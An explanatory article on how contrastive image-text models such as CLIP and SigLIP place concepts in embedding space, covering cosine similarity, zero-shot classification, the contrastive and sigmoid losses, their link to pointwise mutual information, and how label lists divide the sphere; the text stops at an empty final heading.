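# How contrastive image-text models represent concepts as regions in embedding space

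## What are CLIP embeddings, and what is a concept region?

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into points in the same space. Training adjusts the networks to place an image close to its own caption and far from other captions. The best-known such model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. People use these models to search and sort images by written description, and developers use the image network to supply visual input to language models.

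CLIP-style models aren't given definitions of concepts, but a user can type "dog" and get back photographs of dogs, so position in the embedding space must somehow correspond to the concept. Researchers often describe the part of the space that corresponds to a concept as a region. But "region" can refer to several different sets of points, and a claim that holds for one set can fail for another.

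### From pictures and captions to points on a sphere

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and titles of English Wikipedia articles, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. Training on captions doesn't limit a model to a fixed list of categories. Most image classifiers of the time learned such a list, like the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark, and needed new labelled pictures for each added category.

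CLIP's two networks are called encoders. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them together. The text encoder is a transformer of the kind used in language models. Each encoder outputs a list of numbers, which a learned matrix converts into an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length d, which is between 512 and 1,024 depending on the model. No one assigns meanings to individual coordinates, so none is reserved for "furry" or "four-legged".

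In the last step the model divides each embedding by its own length. Every image and every text then has an embedding of length 1, which is a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and only its direction carries information. To compare two embeddings u and v, the model takes their dot product:

u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

For vectors u and v of length 1, the dot product u·v equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is called cosine similarity. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The squared straight-line distance between the two points is 2 − 2u·v, so ranking by cosine similarity and ranking by closeness give the same order. Training with a contrastive loss raises the cosine similarity of true image-text pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones.

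### Classifying without labelled examples

Radford and colleagues also used the trained model for zero-shot classification, which means classifying images from a dataset without having labelled examples from it. For example, to sort pictures into dog, cat and car, the model embeds "A photo of a dog." and the equivalent sentences for cat and car with the text encoder, and embeds each picture with the image encoder. It then chooses the label whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine with the picture's embedding. To get probabilities, the model multiplies the cosines by a learned factor (one divided by the temperature) and applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.

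Suppose the cosines are 0.28 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.19 for car, and the factor is 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues allowed. The scores are then 28, 25 and 19, and dog receives a probability of about 95%, even though its cosine is only 0.03 higher than cat's. Only the differences between the cosines matter, so 0.58, 0.55 and 0.49 would give the same result.

The wording of the labels matters too. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, and the word alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone, and that combining 80 templates added another 3.5. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how to combine templates by embedding every prompt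 for a class, averaging the vectors, and rescaling the average to length 1. The point that represents "dog" is therefore often based on the average of several sentence embeddings, and changing the sentences moves it.

With these refinements, the best 2021 model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, up from 11.5% for the earlier zero-shot method that Radford and colleagues compared it with. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. CLIP did much worse on some specialised tasks, such as counting objects and classifying satellite images.

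Later models keep the two encoders and the shared sphere but change the data and sometimes the loss. Cherti and colleagues trained OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, on up to 2.3 billion public image-text pairs, and their best model reached 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, used a dataset of 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages. It replaced CLIP's comparison among captions with a separate match-or-mismatch decision for each pair, and added further objectives such as captioning. The largest SigLIP 2 model reached 85.0% on ImageNet. *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) stayed closer to CLIP's training method and extended it to web data from around the world. Meta (2025) reports that the model covers 329 languages and reaches 81.3% on ImageNet.

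The design was still widely used in late 2026. In *When Does Sharing Work?*, for example, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from SigLIP 2 to build a single encoder for images, video and audio. The loss and the training data both affect where embeddings are placed, so a measurement on one of these models may not hold for another.

### How much room there is on the sphere

Two random directions in 512 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, unlike in three dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d, so the cosine has mean 0 and typical size 1/√d. This typical size is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.044 in 512, where it corresponds to an angle about 2.5 degrees from a right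 angle. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes two random vectors in high dimensions as "almost always almost orthogonal" (perpendicular). Nearly all of the sphere's surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever point one picks as the north pole.

A space of 512 dimensions holds only 512 exactly perpendicular directions. If small deviations from a right angle are allowed, the number can grow exponentially with the dimension d, a result that *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits to Paul Kainen and Věra Kůrková in 1993. A short proof in the University of Washington's *521 lecture 7* sets every coordinate of each vector at random to +1/√d or −1/√d. By a standard bound, the chance that a given pair has a cosine outside the range from −ε to ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Among m vectors there are fewer than m²/2 pairs. If m is no larger than e^(dε²/4), the chance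 that any pair falls outside the range is below 1, so some set of m vectors has no such pair.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions depends heavily on the tolerance. For d = 512, the formula guarantees about 100,000 directions at ε = 0.3 but only 167 at ε = 0.2, which is fewer than the 512 perpendicular axes that exist anyway. These figures are lower bounds, because choosing directions at random fits fewer of them than a careful arrangement could. The true maximum is hard to find, and for dimension 768, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives only bounds. Still, a model with 512 coordinates can represent far more than 512 concepts as separate directions, with slight interference between them.

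Two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.2 in 512 dimensions is more than four times the typical random value. But trained embeddings do not spread evenly over the sphere, so a high cosine may be misleading because it reflects something that most embeddings share. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, encountered this problem when they tried to predict how well each of 70 image encoders of many types would work with a language model, using a score based on which images lie near each other. The score's rank correlation with actual performance rose from 0.19 to 0.78 after they rescaled the embeddings so that a few high-variance directions no longer dominated.

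### Four things "region" can mean

Take the concept dog. Write t_dog for the embedding of its text and v for the embedding of an image.

The label cell of "dog" is the set of points v for which t_dog·v is larger than t_k·v for every other label k on a given list. Zero-shot classification uses this region, which is defined only relative to the list. If the list contains only "dog" and "car", the cell is exactly half of the sphere. This half presumably includes most photographs of cats, and it also includes vast areas where no image falls. Adding "cat" to the list shrinks the cell without moving any embedding.

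The occupied region is the part of the sphere where the embeddings of dog pictures fall. It depends on the image encoder and on which images count as dog pictures (a cartoon or a tail behind a fence might not), but not on any text. Researchers can only estimate the region from samples, and it is probably better pictured as a cloud that thins out than as a patch with an edge. The embedding of a photograph of a dog on a sofa falls in the occupied regions for both dogs and sofas, so these regions can overlap, unlike label cells from the same list.

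A spherical cap around the text embedding is the set of points v with t_dog·v > c, for some threshold c. An image search that returns everything above a minimum score uses a cap. The cap doesn't depend on rival labels, but someone has to choose c, and the choice matters a lot because caps in high dimensions are tiny. In 512 dimensions, the cap with c = 0.3 covers less than one ten-billionth of the sphere's surface, while the cell in the dog-or-car list covers half.

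The last sense starts from a concept direction, a vector w that stands for "dog", and takes all points v with a large component along it, meaning w·v > b. On the unit sphere this set is also a cap, centred on w, but w comes from a different source. A researcher may obtain w by training a linear classifier on labelled pictures, or from a method that breaks embeddings into many components, and such a w need not lie near the caption or any dog picture. Suppose, in a toy space of three dimensions, that all dog pictures sit at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and all cat pictures at (0.8, 0, 0.6). The second axis separates them perfectly, with a component of 0.6 for dogs and 0 for cats, but it is 53 degrees from every dog picture. The first coordinate is the largest, but it can't distinguish the animals because it is 0.8 for both.

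The four definitions can give different results for a photograph of a wolf. If the list contains only dog and car, the photograph's embedding almost certainly lies in the dog cell, but it probably won't once "wolf" is added. Only testing the encoder can show whether the embedding falls among those of real dogs. Whether it lies inside the cap depends on c, and its component along w depends on whether the pictures used to compute w included wolves as non-dogs.

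### Concepts as regions in cognitive science

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) trace the idea that a concept is a region of a space to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who observed in 1987 that an object or situation hardly ever recurs in exactly the same form. A concept that covered only a single point would be useless for recognising the next instance, so it has to cover a region. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed this into a theory of conceptual spaces, whose axes belong to domains such as colour, size and shape. He proposed that natural concepts, roughly those that many languages have words for and that people learn without much instruction, form convex regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. If each concept has a prototype, or most typical example, and each new item is assigned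 to the nearest prototype, the space divides into Voronoi cells, which are always convex. Some versions of the theory allow for vague boundaries. For example, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, represent each concept by a bell-shaped distribution.

Concepts can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions, as when a bachelor is defined as an unmarried adult man. A person either meets those conditions or does not, regardless of what other concepts are in play. With prototypes, membership comes in degrees, and a concept's border depends on where its neighbours' prototypes lie. Zero-shot classification uses text embeddings as prototypes. Since cosine and distance give the same ranking, each label's cell is a Voronoi cell. These cells are convex on the sphere, meaning that the shorter arc between two points in a cell stays inside it. This convexity follows from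 picking the label with the largest cosine, so it would hold even for encoders that had learned nothing. Gärdenfors's hypothesis can therefore be tested on CLIP-style models only by examining the occupied regions, because the classification rule does not determine their shape.

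## What does contrastive training make similarity mean?

A contrastive loss only compares a photograph's own caption with the other captions in the same batch, and a caption's own image with the other images. It sets no target for the cosine similarity between a dog photograph and the word "dog". Under ideal conditions, the resulting score measures how much an image raises the chance of a caption, which differs from how likely the caption is and from whether it is true.

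### The loss on a small batch

Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs. Write v_i for the embedding of image i, t_i for the embedding of its caption, and τ for the temperature. A softmax over the captions gives p_ik, the model's probability that caption k belongs to image i. A softmax over the images gives q_ik, the probability that image i belongs to caption k:

p_ik = exp(v_i·t_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(v_i·t_j/τ)

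q_ik = exp(v_i·t_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(v_j·t_k/τ)

The loss averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the true pairs:

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i (log p_ii + log q_ii)

Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, call this the symmetric InfoNCE loss. Suppose a batch holds three pairs with these invented cosines:

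| | "a dog" | "a cat" | "a car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| cat photo | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| car photo | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

At τ = 0.01 the dog photo's scores are 30, 28 and 20. The softmax gives its own caption a probability of 0.881, the cat caption 0.119 and the car caption less than 0.0001, so this row contributes −log 0.881 = 0.127. The cat row contributes 0.018 and the car row almost nothing, for an average of 0.048. The same calculation down the columns gives an average of 0.032, and the loss is the mean of the two, 0.040. A model that guessed at random among three captions would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

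As in zero-shot classification, only the differences between cosines matter, so the loss doesn't require different models to produce cosines at the same overall level. In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2024) report an average cosine of about 0.22 for true pairs from one caption dataset under OpenAI's CLIP, and 0.42 for the same dataset under a CLIP model they trained themselves. They also point out that the loss compares images only with texts. It doesn't directly constrain the cosine between two images, even though people often use CLIP embeddings to find similar pictures.

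### How competitors move an embedding

The gradient of the loss shows which captions affect an image most. Take the image-to-text term for image i, which is −log p_ii, and differentiate it with respect to v_i. Training moves against the gradient, in the direction

(1/τ) (t_i − Σ_k p_ik t_k)

The first part pulls the image towards its own caption. The second pushes it away from a weighted average of all the captions in the batch, where each weight is the softmax probability of that caption. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the same expression can take another form:

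(1/τ) Σ_{k≠i} p_ik (t_i − t_k)

For the dog photo, this comes to 11.9 times (t_dog − t_cat) plus about 0.004 times (t_dog − t_car). The coefficient for the cat caption is about 3,000 times the one for the car caption, so nearly all of the movement is along the difference between "a dog" and "a cat". The model already separates the dog photo from the car caption, so separating them further would barely reduce the loss.

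The text-to-image term adds a similar force, with the weights q_ik in place of p_ik. Training moves embeddings only by changing the encoder's parameters, so each update moves many embeddings at once. Normalisation removes any part of the force that would only lengthen or shorten the vector.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, tested how much training depends on the mismatched pairs that the model finds most plausible. They used SigLIP's sigmoid loss, which also pushes hardest on these pairs. In batches of about 16,000 pairs, they left out most of the mismatched ones. ImageNet accuracy barely fell when they kept only the most plausible mismatched pairs, and it fell further when they kept a random selection. Keeping only the least plausible, they report, "does not work at all".

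A concept's position depends on which alternatives the training captions contain. Training repeatedly pushes images of poodles and spaniels apart if the captions often distinguish the two breeds, but the loss does little to separate them if the captions use only the word "dog" for both.

### Temperature, batch size and false negatives

The temperature τ sets how strongly the push concentrates on the mismatched pairs with the highest similarity. If τ rises from 0.01 to 0.1 in the example, the dog photo's probabilities become 0.457, 0.374 and 0.168, and the cat caption pushes only 2.2 times as hard as the car caption.

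A low temperature is also necessary because cosines have a small range. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives typical CLIP cosines of about 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for others. At τ = 1, a caption at 0.3 would receive only 1.2 times the probability of a caption at 0.1. In a batch of 32,768, even a cosine of 1 for the true caption and −1 for all the others would give the true caption a probability of about 0.0002. Wang and Isola (2020) note in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that scaling up all the vectors can make the softmax arbitrarily sharp. A network without normalisation could therefore sharpen it by producing longer vectors, but when every length is fixed at 1, only the temperature can do this.

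Batch size determines how many non-matching captions each image is compared with during training. A batch of three random pairs from the web will rarely include two animals, but a batch of 32,768 will include many. Zhai and colleagues found that their sigmoid models did best with batches of about 32,000 pairs and their softmax models with about 98,000. Both did worse at 307,000.

Larger batches also contain more false negatives, which are captions that suit an image but came with a different one. If 2% of captions are "a dog", a photo with that caption in a batch of 32,768 is compared with about 655 other copies of the same caption, and the loss treats each copy as a mismatch. The loss assumes that other images' captions are unrelated, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is "usually noisy and imperfect". A caption that suits the image also gets a high softmax probability,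 so the gradient pushes the two embeddings apart more strongly than it would for an unrelated caption.

Besides adding noise, false negatives push images away from each caption in proportion to the caption's overall frequency, which corrects the score for that frequency.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola gave an influential description of the loss in terms of two geometric properties, alignment and uniformity. They studied models with a single encoder, in which a positive pair is usually two random crops of the same picture. Alignment means that the two members of a positive pair have nearby embeddings, and they measured it by the average distance between those embeddings. Uniformity means that embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the unit sphere. They measured it by the logarithm of the average of exp(−c‖u − w‖²) over random pairs of embeddings u and w, for a constant c >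 0. This measure is lowest when the embeddings are uniform.

They then proved that, for a fixed temperature, the loss minus log M approaches a sum of two terms as the number M of negative examples grows:

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E_x log E_x′ exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ)

Here f is the encoder, x and y form a positive pair, x′ is an independent random example, and E denotes an average. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and a perfectly uniform distribution, where one is possible, minimises the second. In a demonstration on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled pictures, the encoders' outputs were points on a circle. Contrastive training spread the points more evenly than training on class labels did, while keeping crops of the same picture close together.

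Alignment and uniformity can't always both be perfect. For example, perfect alignment on a finite dataset would place all the crops of a picture at one point, leaving only finitely many points, which can't cover the sphere uniformly.

Alignment is harder with captions than with crops, because one caption can suit many images and one image can suit many captions. Uesaka and colleagues give the example of "a photo of dogs" and "a photo of poodles". A poodle picture could have either caption, so perfect alignment would put the picture and both captions at the same point. Every photo of dogs would then have to be at that point too. A caption used with many different images can at best lie somewhere among them, which is one reason frequent concepts tend to lie near the mean of the embeddings.

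A low contrastive loss doesn't require matching pairs to be close in absolute terms. In *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) analysed models that learn the temperature during training, in the idealised case where every image has exactly one correct caption. They showed that the image-to-text InfoNCE loss can approach zero whenever each image is more similar to its own caption than to any other by some margin, because lowering the temperature magnifies that margin. In eight SigLIP models, the average cosine between ImageNet pictures and their correct labels ranged from only 0.095 to 0.138, which corresponds to angles above 80 degrees, while incorrect labels averaged between −0.04 and 0.

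Wang and Isola identify two effects of the contrastive loss, which favors placing matching pairs nearby and spreading embeddings evenly. But "nearby" here means nearer than the mismatched alternatives, and the even spread is only a tendency.

### The best score is pointwise mutual information

The loss also has an exact interpretation in terms of probabilities. Let p(y) be the overall probability of caption y in the training data, and p(y|x) its probability for image x. Imagine drawing an image, one caption from p(y|x) and N − 1 captions from p(y), and then shuffling the captions. Someone who knew all the probabilities could use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that caption k is the one that came with the image:

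P(k is the true caption) = r(x, y_k) / Σ_j r(x, y_j), where r(x, y) = p(y|x) / p(y)

The ratio r is how many times likelier the caption becomes once the image is known. Image-to-text InfoNCE is lowest, on average, when the softmax reproduces these chances. The softmax has the form exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), where the score s is the cosine divided by τ, so it matches when exp(s) is proportional to r:

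s(x, y) = log r(x, y) + b(x)

The offset b(x) can differ between images because it cancels in the softmax over captions. *OODBench* (2026) derives this one-directional result and notes that such a score ranks the captions for any one image by log r.

The text-to-image half of the loss removes the remaining freedom. By the definition of conditional probability, r also equals p(x|y)/p(x), so the same argument gives a score of log r plus an offset that depends only on the caption. Both conditions hold if the offset is a single constant C:

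s(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] + C

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the caption. It is positive if the image makes the caption more likely, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the caption less likely. Uesaka and colleagues restate a 2023 proof that a score of this form minimises the symmetric loss when the score can be any function of image and caption. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) uses this result to estimate r from trained models.

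For a model that reached this ideal, the cosine would equal τ × (PMI + C). When τ is small, small differences in cosine can therefore represent large differences in evidence. At τ = 0.01, raising the cosine by 0.007 would double the ratio r, and raising it by 0.01 would multiply r by about 2.7.

The average PMI over true pairs is the mutual information between images and captions, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on mutual information of log N − L. A perfect score on a batch of three pairs therefore establishes at most 1.1 nats of information (the unit used with natural logarithms), while a batch of 32,768 can establish up to 10.4. Maximising mutual information does not alone explain why training succeeds, because Wang and Isola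 cite experiments in which tighter bounds on it led to worse performance on later tasks.

### Why "poodle" can beat "dog"

Consider a photograph of a poodle, and treat each word as a complete caption. The numbers are invented.

| Caption | Probability for this photo | Probability overall | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 3.0 |
| poodle | 0.20 | 0.001 | 200 | 5.3 |
| groomer | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 50 | 3.9 |
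| mammal | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.7 |

People would caption a photo of a poodle "dog" twice as often as "poodle". But "dog" is common across all captions, so the photo makes it only 20 times likelier than usual, compared with 200 times for "poodle". An ideal contrastive model therefore gives "poodle" the higher score. In a zero-shot choice between the two, "poodle" gets a probability of 200/220, or 91%, even though both words are correct. At τ = 0.01, their cosine similarities to the photo would differ by 0.023.

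The last two rows show that a caption's score can differ from its truth. The photo shows no groomer, but businesses that groom dogs post many pictures of poodles, so "groomer" still scores above "dog". Every poodle is a mammal, but people rarely write "mammal" under a photo of one, so this true caption scores lowest.

Multiplying a caption's ratio by its overall probability gives its probability given the image, which is 20 × 0.02 = 0.40 for "dog" and 200 × 0.001 = 0.20 for "poodle". Zero-shot classification skips this step, so it gives the probability that each label is correct if all the labels on the list were equally common. This suits a benchmark with the same number of pictures per class, but it doesn't estimate what a person would write.

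### Scoring each pair separately

To judge each pair separately, SigLIP's loss passes each score through the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

L_sig = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_k log σ(z_ik (a v_i·t_k + b))

Here z_ik is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatched one, a is a learned factor with the same role as 1/τ, and b is a learned bias. No other captions or images appear in a pair's term. This seems at first to be the membership test that CLIP lacks, since a probability above one half would mean that the caption matches.

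What the probability means still depends on the batch, however. A batch of N pairs gives N true combinations and N(N − 1) mismatched ones, so each true pair comes with N − 1 mismatched pairs. True pairs follow the joint distribution p(x, y), while mismatched pairs follow p(x)p(y). The odds that a given combination is a true pair are therefore r(x, y)/(N − 1), and the best unconstrained score is the logarithm of those odds:

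a v·t + b = PMI − log(N − 1)

Wu, Tsirigotis and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *FLAM* while adapting the loss to sounds and their descriptions. The score is zero, meaning even odds, when the image makes the caption N − 1 times more likely than it would be without the image. With a batch size of N = 32,768, "poodle" in the example above has odds of 200/32,767, or a match probability of 0.6%, and "dog" has a probability of 0.06%. An ideal model would therefore classify both correct captions as mismatches. With a batch size of 101, the probabilities would be 67% and 17%, only because training would include fewer mismatched pairs.

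Trained models offer a rough check. For N = 32,768, log(N − 1) is 10.4, so the simple prediction for the bias is −10.4. Wu and colleagues find good agreement with SigLIP's bias of −10, but that is only the value Zhai and colleagues started training with. For a base-size SigLIP model, Bangachev and colleagues report learned values of about −12.9 for the bias and 117.8 for the factor a. The learned bias has the right sign and order of magnitude but is 2.5 lower than predicted. This doesn't contradict the formula, which fixes only the sum a v·t + b, so a lower bias can compensate if all the cosines are somewhat higher.

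Changing the mix of pairs is a better test. Zhai and colleagues did this by omitting mismatched pairs (negatives), reducing their number from about 16,000 per true pair to 1.6. The learned bias and the scores generally rose as this number fell, which the formula predicts.

With the learned values, the score is zero at a cosine of 12.9/117.8, or about 0.11. For a model of this size and image resolution, Bangachev and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.097 between ImageNet pictures and their correct labels, which gives a match probability of only about 18%. If the model were ideal and its batch size 32,768, a typical picture would make its label about 7,000 times likelier. That is strong evidence, but even odds would require a factor of 32,767. A short label such as "goldfish" can't identify its picture as precisely as a full caption can.

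The sigmoid loss puts all pairs on a common scale. Bangachev and colleagues show that reaching zero loss requires one threshold that separates all true pairs from all mismatched ones, whereas image-to-text InfoNCE allows a different threshold for each image. This result does not establish whether a common threshold can detect concepts in practice. For zero-shot classification, people usually apply a softmax to SigLIP's scores as well (*BiCLIP*, 2026). The bias then cancels, and each label's probability depends on the scores of the other labels, as in CLIP.

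### What keeps real scores from the ideal

The PMI result assumes that the score can be any function, but CLIP-style models have to compute it from a dot product. Uesaka and colleagues show that this limits the scores a model can represent. Take a table of cosines with n images as rows and n captions as columns. If the embeddings have d coordinates, the table's rank, or number of linearly independent rows, is at most d, and adding a constant to every entry can raise it only to d + 1. For d = 512 the limit is 513, whereas a PMI table for 10,000 images and captions could have a rank of up to 10,000. If the PMI table's rank exceeds the limit, the model must get some entries wrong at any temperature.

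This is less serious when the true table has more structure. If images of poodles and spaniels raise the chances of most captions by similar amounts, their rows are nearly the same, and a few hundred dimensions may be enough for a good approximation. Uesaka and colleagues also prove that if every score is within Δ of the ideal, the error adds at most 2Δ to the loss of a suitable linear classifier built on the embeddings. They propose representing each input by a weighted set of points, which can approximate PMI more closely than a single point.

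Most long captions occur only once in the training data, so no model can learn their PMI by counting. The encoders have to estimate it from similar images and texts, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that these estimates are correct.

Even a perfect estimate of PMI would reflect how people caption pictures, not what the pictures contain. Eslami and de Melo cite evidence that captions usually contain less detail than their images, and people don't omit details at random. Suppose that "yellow" appears in 1% of all captions and also in 1% of captions for ripe bananas, because people seldom mention a banana's usual colour. The ratio of these frequencies is 1, so the PMI is zero. If 10% of captions for yellow cars include the word, the PMI for those pictures is 2.3. An ideal contrastive model would score "yellow" higher for the car than for the banana, even if the two were exactly the same colour.

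## How does a list of labels divide the space?

In zero-shot classification, the user's list of labels divides the whole unit sphere into label cells. The decision rule determines the cells' boundaries, which move when someone rewords a label or changes the list.

### The decision rule and its boundaries

Suppose the list has K labels. As before, the classifier picks the label k with the largest dot product v·t_k, and a softmax over the values v·t_k/τ gives each label's probability p_k. Label i beats label j when v·t_i is larger than v·t_j, which is the same as

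v·(t_i − t_j) > 0

The points where the left side equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. This hyperplane passes through the centre of the sphere at right angles to t_i − t_j and cuts the sphere in half. In three dimensions, the cut is a great circle, like the equator. Since t_i and t_j both have length 1, the hyperplane lies midway between them.

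To win an image, label i has to beat each of its K − 1 rivals. Its cell is therefore the overlap of K − 1 half-spaces, and this makes it convex. Take two points a and b in the cell. Up to rescaling, every point on the shorter arc between them is a mixture ra + sb, where r and s are not negative and not both zero. For any rival j,

(ra + sb)·(t_i − t_j) = r a·(t_i − t_j) + s b·(t_i − t_j)

Label i scores higher than label j at both a and b, so the right side is positive and label i also scores higher at every point between them. The cell for label i contains that label's text embedding, t_i, because t_i has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with any other unit vector, so no cell is empty. A cell may still contain no images.

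The choice of label depends only on the image embedding's dot products with the differences between label embeddings, and K labels have at most K − 1 independent differences. If the labels are dog, cat and car, only two directions out of 512 matter. Moving an image embedding along any of the 510 dimensions orthogonal to those two never changes its label. The dog cell therefore contains every image that scores higher for "dog" than for "cat" or "car", whatever else the image shows.

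The cells also cover the whole sphere, because some label always has the largest dot product (exact ties occur only on boundaries). Even a picture of random noise therefore gets a label, and that label's probability may be high. If the noise has a cosine of 0.16 with "dog" and 0.13 and 0.12 with the other two labels, and 1/τ is 100, "dog" receives 94%. The classifier can't return "none of these" without an added threshold or other test.

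### One image, three lists

Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.28 with "dog", 0.26 with "cat" and 0.20 with "car". These cosines are invented. The table gives the probability of each label in three different lists, using CLIP's scale of 100.

| Label | Cosine | Dog, cat, car | Cat, car | Puppy, dog, cat, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| puppy | 0.285 | | | 0.59 |
| dog | 0.28 | 0.88 | | 0.36 |
| cat | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.05 |
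| car | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

With the first list, the image lies in the dog cell. If the texts for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.9, the image is only about 2.6 degrees from the boundary between their cells. Removing "dog" puts the image in the cat cell with near certainty, because "car" is the only other label left. Adding "puppy" puts it in a new cell that covers part of the old dog cell.

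The ratio between the probabilities of two given labels is the same on every list that contains both:

p_i / p_j = exp((v·t_i − v·t_j)/τ)

"Dog" is 7.4 times as probable as "cat" with or without "puppy" in the list, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Because this ratio is fixed, adding "puppy" lowers both probabilities by the same factor. "Dog" falls from 0.88 to 0.36, although the animal is no less likely to be a dog, and "dog" and "puppy" together get 0.95. A low top probability can therefore result from near-synonyms in the list rather than an unclear image.

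OpenAI's researchers found a serious case of this dependence when they tested the original CLIP on photographs of faces. Their list combined labels for race and gender with labels related to crime and to animals. Of the photographs of children aged 3 to 9, 35.0% received a crime or animal label. After the researchers added the label "child", the share fell to 4.3%. For people in their twenties, it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. Many of the children's photographs had received offensive labels partly because the original list had no better match.

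The probabilities are also too extreme on average, even when the correct label is on the list. In *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Levine, Pikus and colleagues compared the probability of the winning label with how often that label was right. For the two models they plotted, these matched best when the scores were divided by a further 1.35 or 1.55. The best divisor hardly depended on the prompt or on whether the list had 10 labels or 1,000. They then learned one divisor per model on ImageNet and applied it to other datasets. For models with vision transformers, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3–7 percentage points to 1–3.

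Dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't move any boundary. With a divisor of 1.5, the probability of "dog" in the first list drops from 0.88 to 0.79 but is still the highest. "Cat" in the second list still gets 0.98, so dividing the scores can't make up for a missing label.

### Moving every label by the same amount

Because only differences between labels matter, the label texts can all move together without affecting any classification. Add a vector c to every text embedding and don't rescale the results. The score of label k becomes

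v·(t_k + c) = v·t_k + v·c

For a given image, the extra term v·c is the same for every label. The winner and all the probabilities stay as they were.

Image search is different because it ranks many images against one text, and v·c varies from image to image. Suppose image A has a cosine of 0.30 with "dog" and image B has 0.28. If v·c is 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, their scores become 0.31 and 0.33, so a search for "dog" ranks B first. Adding a vector g to every image embedding has the opposite effect. It adds g·t_k to label k's score for every image, so the image ranking for each text stays the same, but labels with a large g·t_k are assigned some images that previously went to neighbouring labels.

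Some researchers use such shifts to bring image and text embeddings closer together, since the two occupy separate parts of the sphere. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, moved the two sets towards each other along the line between their averages and then classified images from ten datasets. Small shifts often helped, but large ones concentrated predictions on a few labels. With a shift that would make the two averages coincide before rescaling, labels with larger bonuses tended to receive more images in every dataset (average rank correlation 0.74). In the worst setting, 33,804 images went from a correct label to an incorrect one, and only 5,238 went the other way. On average, five labels per dataset received two thirds of the newly misclassified images.

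Sato and colleagues then subtracted the bonuses from the scores. This spread the predictions more evenly and, in most datasets, recovered part of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that the bonuses caused much of the loss.

They rescaled all embeddings to length 1 after the shift, so the simple formulas hold only approximately in their experiments. Rescaling divides each label's score by the length of t_k + c, which varies between labels unless c has the same dot product with every t_k. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proves that shifting one set of embeddings at right angles to the flat subspace that contains it doesn't change which of its members is nearest to any point in the other set. Shifting all the texts equally in such a direction therefore doesn't change which label a classifier picks, even if it compares distances or rescales the vectors.

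### Wording and averaging

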